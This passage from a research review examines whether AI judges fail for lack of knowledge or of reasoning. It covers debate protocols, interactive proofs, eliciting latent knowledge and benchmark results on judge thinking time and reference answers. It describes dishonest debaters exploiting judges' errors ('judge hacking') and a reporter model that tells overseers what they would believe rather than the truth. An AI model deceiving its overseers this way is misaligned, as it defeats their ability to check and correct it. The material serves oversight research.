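Li and colleagues add a rule that arguments must be stable. In their example, Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support some assumption. If she says that 66 do, but at most 49 really do, then at least 17 of the papers she counts don't support it. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't. If she says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn her majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules then let Bob show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors,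 and she loses.

If each paper needs a similar argument of its own, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim falls to one in 16. About 47 repeats would then catch a dishonest Alice 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would take 99 × 99 = 9,801 checks. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially less work if it can use human judgments only by asking for them one at a time.

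### The judge must be right about the last claim

Each of these debates ends with a small claim that the judge decides, and the proofs assume that the judge decides it correctly. In most of this work, the verdict on that claim comes from an oracle, an imaginary source whose answers are correct by definition. This assumption is mild when the claim is one step of a program, but it removes the whole difficulty when the claim is a fact that the judge has never learned. For example, a debate about how many full years the station was open might come down to the claim that it opened on 14 May 1887, which cannot be broken down further. A judge who does not know the date has no better grounds for deciding this claim than the original one.

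Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a construction that makes the problem precise, although their purpose is to count the bits a judge must read. Applied to the station example, the construction has two worlds that differ only in the opening date, which is 14 May in one and 14 June in the other. In each world, the honest debater argues for the true date, and the dishonest one says exactly what an honest debater would say in the other world. The two transcripts are therefore identical. A judge that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. It can avoid this only by looking up the date.

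Questioning the strong model increases the maximum a judge can learn, but in this construction the judge gains nothing from the exchange, because honest testimony is uninformative when it can be imitated perfectly.

The two worlds must agree on everything else the judge can check, but real facts usually leave other traces. The honest debater can point to one, such as the passenger who boarded in May 1887, and the dishonest debater has no equally good reply. So debate can help an ignorant judge by leading it to a related fact that it already knows or can look up. When a fact is isolated and the judge has no source to consult, debate gives the judge only the debaters' word.

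Repeating a debate can also multiply the judge's mistakes. In the example of the 99 papers, a perfect judge who checks eight random picks will catch a dishonest Alice about 90% of the time. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, an honest Alice passes all eight checks only 43% of the time. If the judge accepts every false claim that sounds plausible, Bob will never expose a plausible lie, however many picks he makes.

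Debaters could also exploit a judge's systematic errors to win dishonestly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical study of this danger by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, who call it judge hacking. A judge might be right about 99% of small claims, but if a dishonest Alice can choose how to split up her argument, she can try to rest it on the other 1%. A judge that accepts every plausible date is especially vulnerable to this.

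Voudouris and his co-authors suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, though its members would have to know different things.

Some supporters of debate state the requirement openly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a training goal that matches what people want. They list "good human input" as a separate condition, alongside debate itself and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

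### Questioning a single model

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust, with no opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adapts the idea to a person reviewing a language model's claim. It allows for the reviewer making mistakes, whereas debate theorists treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

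The reviewer picks a detail, the model supplies it, and the reviewer checks it. Each passed check adds evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out first.

One suitable check tests a model's claim that one matrix (a table of numbers), C, is the product of two others, A and B. The reviewer writes down a random column x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results still agree at most half the time, so a wrong product survives five such checks at most one time in 32, if the reviewer makes no mistakes. More checks would lower that figure, but each one also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a correct product by mistake. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the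 time, a correct product passes all five at least 95% of the time. At 90% per check, the guaranteed minimum is only 59%.

The theorem requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass each check, no matter how the model replies, and that limit has to come from the task itself. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule can get such a limit by checking a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has 50 requirements and breaks at least one, each random check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a violation.

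The reviewer can't check the station's opening date this way without a timetable. The reviewer can ask the model when the first train ran or who attended the ceremony, but a model that is wrong about the date can answer as fluently as one that is right. In the theory, requests for clarification can guide later checks but do not count as evidence.

The same work includes simulations in which one language model defended its answers to two sets of expert-level questions and another reviewed them. Answers the reviewing model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. In two further tests, the reviewing model rejected most defences of deliberately wrong answers. These results do not test the theorem, because there is no guaranteed limit on how often a false claim gets past a language model's objections.

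### Eliciting latent knowledge

People might train a strong model to report what it already knows instead of judging its arguments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a model that uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to forecast what the camera will show. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system searches for plans that lead to such forecasts.

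Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while a fake picture covers the camera, and the predictor would still forecast an image of the diamond on its pedestal. But to forecast that image correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it contains information about the theft, and people who could extract that information would not need to understand how the trick works. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all.

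Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

Training might produce a reporter that is a direct translator. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator would turn this into an answer in human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". But training might instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

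| Situation | Where the diamond is | Label a person gives | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Theft in plain view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft behind a faked picture | Stolen | In the vault | Stolen | In the vault |

Training scores a reporter by how well its answers match the labels. In the first two situations, the honest direct translator and the dishonest human simulator both match every label, so they get the same score. If the data include situations like the third, where the label is wrong, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong in this way, the direct translator matches 980 and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

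Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and they do not claim that training will produce the human simulator. They want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they look for any believable case in which a strategy fails. Their argument therefore shows that this strategy is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

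Labels like those in the third row could be common when a judge lacks facts. Each time the judge accepts a wrong but plausible date, it creates a label that rewards a reporter for saying what the judge would believe. Researchers have since tried many ways of finding out what a model knows without relying on a judge's beliefs, which a later section covers.

### Disagreement over how far these methods can reach

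Christiano, who helped invent debate, doubted in 2020 that it would be enough on its own, because he expected that it would eventually fail to bring out some of a model's knowledge. An expert may sense from years of experience that a piece of software will be hard to maintain, but be able to justify that judgment only by pointing to a good track record. A model could have many intuitions like this, formed from far more data than any person has seen. Debaters would then be unable to break them down into smaller claims for the judge to follow. He did not think the problem was specific to debate, and knew of no approach that made real progress on it, at least in theory.

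Paul Christiano is still cautious. According to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's summary in November 2026, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Irving has continued to work on debate and is more hopeful. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, for 90 minutes, much of it about scalable oversight. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, aligning AI systems much more capable than people, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

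In an online discussion, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more trials with human participants and for datasets that test for the problem directly. If he is right, a trial in which the honest debater usually wins could still miss obfuscated arguments, the kind that worry theorists most.

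## Experiments that give models and judges more time to think

Theory does not settle how many of a judge's wrong verdicts come from missing facts. The simplest way to study this is to vary how long the model thinks while keeping the model, the questions and the instructions the same.

### Answering from memory

Zhao and colleagues, who proved a limit on what thinking alone can add, also measured what it adds in practice. They had 14 models answer questions from three collections, without access to documents or search. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions like those people type into a search engine, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". FRAMES contains questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

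How the researchers lengthened the thinking depended on the model. Some models have an effort setting, usually low, medium or high, and others accept a limit on the number of thinking tokens. For the rest, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know", so each reply counted as right, wrong or declined.

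Most models' accuracy barely changed with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings, but its accuracy on all three collections stayed almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4 thought for nearly three times as long and gained less than two percentage points. On FRAMES, whose questions resemble the combined version of the station question, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more, but mainly because the smallest limit, 256 tokens, had cut off their reasoning.

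The curves are flat only after the first stretch of thinking. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with reasoning almost entirely off, and 41.4% at low effort, where it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%, so it was not just guessing more often. Two small Qwen3 models gained nothing from the same change and stayed at 3% to 4%. A few hundred tokens may be enough for a model to recall most of the facts it can, and the small models probably had few to recall.

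Longer thinking also made several models answer more questions wrongly. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Questions that gpt-oss-20b had declined at low effort accounted for 95% of its new wrong answers. Two other models gave fewer wrong answers when they thought for longer, for a similar reason. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an error on SimpleQA, it declined to answer. In both groups, the extra time mostly changed how willing a model was to answer rather than how much it got right.

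Repeated sampling had a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues took 15 answers to each question and used the most common one, accuracy hardly changed for four of the five models they tested. All five gave fewer wrong answers, in most cases because they declined to answer more often.

An example from gpt-oss-20b's reasoning suggests why longer thinking can make a model bolder. The model first guessed that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the year and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human habit of looking for support for existing beliefs.

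They also recorded where the final wrong answer first appeared in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 46% of the way through at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. This suggests that the model spent most of the extra time after it had come up with the wrong answer. The answer still appeared after more text at high effort, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long.

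A judge that can refer difficult cases to a person could go wrong in the same way. After thinking for longer, it might refer fewer cases and judge more cases incorrectly. This is an extrapolation, because Zhao and colleagues tested answers, not verdicts.

### Thinking with a search tool

Zhao and colleagues then gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require hard-to-find information. In one question, the model must name a 1980s animated film from clues about a 2023 article on the film's allegory. When the model had a search tool, more compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

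The model improved with extra time when it could search, so its flat curve without search is less likely to have been caused by a general inability to reason for longer. However, extra compute also let the model retrieve more evidence, so the result does not show how much of the gain with search came from thinking. Separating the two would require an experiment that fixes the documents and varies only how long the model thinks about them.

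### Where thinking helps a judge

Thinking has clearer benefits for judges, at least in some subjects. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, or weights). They used RewardBench, where a judge sees two replies to a request and picks the better one. They switched reasoning on or off but did not vary its length. The table gives each judge's accuracy without and with reasoning.

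| Type of request | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

On the reasoning questions (mathematics and code), all three judges gained about 20 points. A judge can check such answers step by step. On safety, no judge gained more than four points. The better reply to a dangerous request depends on a policy about what to refuse, and a judge that doesn't know the policy can't easily work it out. A written checklist raised the middle model's accuracy on safety to 84.5% but did not help the smallest model.

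Thinking also made the judges less biased. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two replies, the largest model kept its verdict 83% of the time without reasoning and 91% of the time with it. So some of the gains in the table may come from less bias rather than better reasoning about the content.

RewardBench has no category for factual recall. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the 2026 comparison of judges with and without reasoning, included factual recall and found that the two kinds of judge usually agreed on it. Together, these studies suggest that thinking helps a judge most when the answer itself contains the evidence needed to judge it.

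### Judging experimental designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) set the task of judging plans for machine learning experiments. They took experiments from papers at leading conferences and had a language model change one detail of each so that the results would no longer support the intended claim. For example, the altered plan might change a second factor along with the one under study, or let a method use data that should have been held back for the final test. The typical plan had about 1,050 words, and the typical change affected 2% of them. Automatic checks removed pairs of original and altered plans if a reader could not detect the flaw without the original paper.

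The judge saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. It got credit for a pair only if it picked the original when the versions were shown in either order, so a judge that guessed at random would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to judge.

Ebadian and colleagues ran models at different effort settings on 1,000 of the pairs and plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens per verdict. They plotted tokens because the settings are not comparable across models; at "low" effort, the Gemini and GPT models wrote roughly ten times as much as Opus 4.7. Every model became more accurate as it used more tokens, though the gains shrank at the higher settings.

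Even so, extra time did not make up for a weaker model. At its lowest setting, Opus 5 matched or beat most of the other models at their best. It may have known more about research methods, reasoned better, or been harder to mislead, but the curves don't show which.

The models' explanations suggest that missing knowledge was not the main problem. Opus 4.6 picked the original plan in about 66% of all presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. For the pairs where it was right in just one order, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare its explanation with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the flaw and why it mattered, yet it chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed.

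In other mistakes, the models noticed the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or treated a more detailed plan as more rigorous. Some claimed to remember the original paper and misquoted it. On a set of 896 difficult pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told what type it was. These hints narrowed the search but did not teach the models anything about research methods.

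Some of the remaining errors may be due to bad labels. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed a sample of pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these reviews that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Among the reviewed pairs that three of the strongest models had all failed, the figure was 66%. Even a perfect judge might therefore score well below 100%, and bad labels could partly explain why scores level off at high effort.

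Judging is also easier when a judge can compare two nearly identical plans, because it can focus on where they differ. An overseer usually has only one plan. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan separately from 0 to 100, every model did worse, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 was still the best, but it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the instructions, including using a separate marking scheme for each pair, did not close the gap. There was also only a weak match between the pairs a model could solve by comparing plans and those it could solve by scoring them separately, so a model's success at comparing plans poorly predicts how well it would review one alone.

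### Judging which research is worth doing

A sound plan can still be a waste of time if the question is unimportant or the method is unlikely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

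The models scored far below that. At maximum effort, most, including Opus 5, did about as well as guessing. Fable 5 did best, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum when comparing proposals. It was also the only model whose accuracy improved with more thinking both when it compared proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score from 40% to 60%. Fable 5's gain was about 11 pairs, and Baig and colleagues varied the thinking time of five models, so one might have improved by luck. The range of thinking times was also narrow, since even at the highest settings the models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per comparison. The researchers, too, had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

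The low scores could come from missing knowledge, poor reasoning or a lack of taste in judging which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted their reasons for disagreeing, which gives some idea of what the task involves. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, a gap that a document could fill. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would correct.

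Larger shares came from differences that neither reading nor a quick search would resolve. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. Such expectations are a kind of knowledge, but people build them through experience and often cannot point to a source. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The only fact a model could be missing in those cases is what these particular researchers prefer.

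Some of the models' mistakes had a different cause. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal to answer a question, and the instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well it did so. The models saw the same instructions but often focused on the question anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, well below chance. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Giving a judge less information would not correct an error caused by missing knowledge, so these mistakes look like bias, although 18 pairs is a very small sample.

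Other tests suggest that models find it harder to choose a research question than to design a study. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which another model ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human experts to reach the same results. But it did not have to choose the problems, and it could learn from each experiment's outcome. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

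The poor scores on TASTE therefore probably reflect a mixture of taste, bias and expectations that come from experience, more than missing facts that a judge could look up. More thinking helps with the flaws in *Tampered ML* because the evidence is in the plan, but much of what makes a proposal promising is not written in the proposal.

### Other explanations for a flat curve

A judge may have useful information and still give the same verdicts however long it thinks. Suppose it is 95% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one, and passes anything above 50%. It passes everything, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, but with a pass mark of 90% it would make no mistakes. This judge has the knowledge it needs but is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often the answers are right. An experimenter who recorded only its verdicts could not distinguish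 its poor calibration from a lack of knowledge.

A judge can also use the extra time badly, as gpt-oss-20b apparently did when it added invented details to a wrong guess. The same number of tokens might help more if the judge used them to recall related facts or look for errors in its first answer, so a flat curve shows only that one way of thinking for longer did not help.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual verdicts. If longer thinking corrects 8 verdicts in 100 and makes 8 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though some of the original errors were reasoning-bound. Experimenters can detect such changes by comparing the verdicts on each question at different settings, as Zhao and colleagues did for wrong answers.

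Models often think for longer when a question is harder, so comparing a model's long and short pieces of reasoning at a single setting would mix the effect of thinking time with the effect of difficulty. In *Tampered ML*, several models wrote more and were less confident when the original plan came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders. Changing the setting while keeping the questions the same avoids this problem.

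Finally, the flattest curves come from tests of recall, whereas a judge has to check answers. A judge can reject a wrong answer by finding one conflict with its existing knowledge, so extra time might help more with checking than with recall. But it might help less if seeing a plausible answer leads the judge to invent support for it.

A more direct test would give judges right and wrong answers to the same factual questions and vary how long they think. It would also check what each judge knows by having it answer the questions itself and pick the right answer from a list. If longer thinking improved verdicts only on questions where the judge showed some knowledge of the answer, that would be much better evidence that the remaining errors come from a lack of knowledge.

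## Experiments that change what the judge knows

Researchers can also keep a judge's thinking time the same and give it information it lacks. If most wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound, this should correct most of them. The interpretation of the result depends on what the judge received. Suppose a hasty judge has accepted 44 as the number of full years the railway station was open. Telling it that the answer is 43 will correct the verdict, even though the judge already had both dates and its error was reasoning-bound. A supplied answer can therefore correct both kinds of error, whereas a supplied fact, such as the opening date, leaves the reasoning to the judge.

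### Judges with an answer key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge that cannot answer a question to a student marking an exam without an answer key. The researchers collected 1,200 answers that six models wrote to 200 questions. Forty of the questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench, a widely used test, and experts wrote the other 160 on business and finance. Three analysts graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% that received no clear verdict.

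Many of the finance questions require both knowledge and calculation. In one, a firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the firm's accounts for 2023. A judge has to know that an accounting standard lets firms spread the cost of low-value leases evenly. It can then calculate that $21,000 over 24 months is $875 a month, or $7,875 for the nine months to December.

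Five of the six models then acted as judges. They reasoned before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five attempts. In one task, the judge had to pick the right answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer. If it changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, the result counted as a tie. The judge had no reference answer, its own answer as a reference, or a worked solution from a human expert. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

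| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Those GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Those GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions it had answered wrongly itself. Those questions may also have been harder to judge for other reasons, but giving GPT-4o an expert solution removed nearly all of the difference.

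The middle column shows what the judge could gain by its own effort, because writing an answer before judging uses more test-time compute. On questions GPT-4o could answer, this raised its agreement from 0.51 to 0.78, so its original verdicts had not made full use of what it could work out. On questions it answered wrongly, agreement fell to 0.14, perhaps because it compared both answers with its own wrong answer. A drop this small could be chance for any one judge, but all five judges' agreement fell on the questions they answered wrongly.

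Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge without them. When judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.63 with expert solutions, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own answers. But when judges chose between two answers, GPT-4o led by 0.64 to 0.56. GPT-4o with expert solutions beat the small model on both tasks, so the solutions narrowed the gap between the judges but did not close it.

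Whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge had expert solutions as references and 0.61 when it had GPT-4o answers that people had checked, a difference that could be chance. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with expert solutions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Unchecked references are therefore risky. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave an area of 0 for a triangle whose area is 3. A strong model can write good references for a weak judge, but only if someone can check them, and checking the strong model's answers was the overseer's original difficulty.

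These gains combine the effect of supplying missing knowledge with two other effects. The expert solutions showed every step of the working, so they also corrected reasoning mistakes, and they reduced the judges' bias toward their own answers. The improvement is therefore an upper limit on what Krumdick and colleagues can attribute to knowledge.

### Judges with and without a document

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, researchers at the company Hosho gave judges source material instead of a solution. In one test, three judges decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% when they saw only the claims, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they also saw the documents. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had almost no advantage over it without the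 documents. Every judge did better with the documents than any judge did without them.

One case from another test shows why. Someone wanted to know what it usually costs to build an extra storey onto a home, and a system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give a figure. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

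In both tests the judge lacked a document, which is different from lacking knowledge of the world. A claim can be true even if a particular document doesn't support it, and a judge can't work out from general knowledge what an unseen document contains. A railway historian who knows when a station opened would still have to read a local leaflet to check which date it gives. The flat results across judges therefore show that a better model cannot make up for a missing document. They do not show whether a judge with more facts in its weights would be better at checking facts about the world.

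Another of the company's tests comes closer to world knowledge. It used 500 questions that each had one correct answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer 45% of them from memory. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It scored 64.5% when it saw only the question and an answer, and 85.2% when it also had a short background passage. Knowledge seems to explain only part of this difference, because the judge scored 79.0% when it saw the answer alone. It rejected 20% of the correct answers in that condition, compared with 54% when it saw the question too.

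The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to guess an answer and then reject anything different. They could not confirm this because the instructions also differed slightly. If they are right, many of the errors occurred because the judge trusted its guess too much, and a judge that recognised it didn't know the answer would have avoided them without learning anything new.

An uninformed judge can reject correct claims rather than accept whatever sounds plausible. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of the correct sentences as wrong when it couldn't see the article, and 31% when it could. It found slightly fewer of the real errors with the article than without, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. In training, a judge that behaved as this one did without the article would mostly penalise good answers.

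Giving the judge more information does not always help. Background material raised its balanced accuracy on dialogues only from 61.4% to 63.9%, and seeing the source document raised its balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Both gains could be due to chance. With the long documents, the judge had the evidence but apparently could not use it. For translations from English into German and Russian, showing the judge the original text reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

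The kind of information also matters. On questions with one correct answer, a human-written reference answer raised balanced accuracy to 91.9%. On news summaries, a judge given a human-written reference did no better than one given nothing, and adding a reference to the article cut the score from 76.9% to 61.8%. This is probably because two good summaries can include different facts, so a judge comparing them will object to true sentences that the reference leaves out. On answers that systems had written from retrieved passages, showing the judge the source of a different answer also did harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

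### Acting on an uninformed judge's advice

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tests what happens when a model revises its work on a judge's advice. The researchers used three tasks: following instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length, answering factual questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They scored the revisions automatically, without a judge. The uninformed judge lacked the material each answer had to be consistent with. For comparison, the researchers also had the model revise without any advice. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct.

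| Task | Before revision | Uninformed judge | Informed judge | Told only to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 84% | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| Factual questions | 77% | 73% | 78% | 74% |
| Arithmetic | 88% | 85% | 86% | 69% |

The uninformed judge's advice did the clearest harm on instructions, where it led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%. This judge saw only the response and none of the instructions, which is harsher than most real settings. In a more realistic version, the judge saw what the user had asked for but not the detailed requirements, and its advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

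On factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background passage. The model did slightly worse after receiving the judge's advice, but also after revising without any, so the advice itself may have done little damage. In arithmetic, telling the model to revise without giving it advice did far more harm than the uninformed judge's advice, perhaps because a model with no evidence to consult abandons answers that were already right.

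A judge needs the missing material and also has to draw correct conclusions from it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the informed judge, the small gain on factual questions could be due to chance, and arithmetic scores ended slightly lower than they began. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, scores rose on all three tasks, by 7 points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on arithmetic.

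The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Of those, 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed. For example, they expected the judge to gain most from sources that they estimated held a lot of information about an answer, but the estimates had almost no correlation with the judge's gains. The evidence therefore supports the broad contrast between informed and uninformed judges much better than it supports any theory of how much information a particular verdict needs. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they made them.

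### Recognising facts without recalling them

None of these experiments controlled what the judges had learned in training. Davidson and colleagues controlled this by inventing facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on ten differently worded sentences about each of 150 facts. Throughout training, they asked the models to name the cure (recall) and to say whether a proposed cure was right (recognition).

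Every model learned to recognize correct answers before it could recall them. For a period, it could judge proposed answers well above chance but could hardly ever produce the answer itself. More training usually closed this gap, though never fully in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

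The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, even though the two were incompatible. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. News and reference works often update facts in the same way, so a judge could accept an outdated answer even after learning the current one.

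Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns for real facts in commercial models. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which range from widely reported to soon forgotten. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled only 50% of the final scores, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%.

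A judge may know enough to check an answer it could not have given. For example, a judge that has read the station's opening date once or twice might reject 14 June even if it could not produce the correct date, 14 May. If so, a test of whether the judge can answer the question itself, like the one Krumdick and colleagues used to sort their results, will overstate how often it lacks the knowledge to check an answer.

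The advantage exists only for facts the judge has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. In smaller models, which are the most likely to be used as cheap judges, recall falls further than recognition, but recognition also gets worse. The table shows averages over the share prices, scores and lottery numbers for three sizes of GPT-5.4 at two effort settings.

| Model and effort | Recalls the fact | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
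|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, medium | 0% | 69% | 17% |

The smallest model did worse than guessing. More effort barely changed recall and made all three models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Balanced accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. With more effort, Google's larger Gemini 3 models performed about the same, and the smallest did slightly worse. This supports the premise that thinking supplies few of the facts a model lacks, although the comparison covers only one step between effort settings.

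The invented facts were also simpler than most of what a judge has to check. Each linked two names in a short, clear sentence, and the models learned them after their main training. A model would probably need to see a fact more often in ordinary text before it could recognise the fact.

### When a judge rejects the fact it is given

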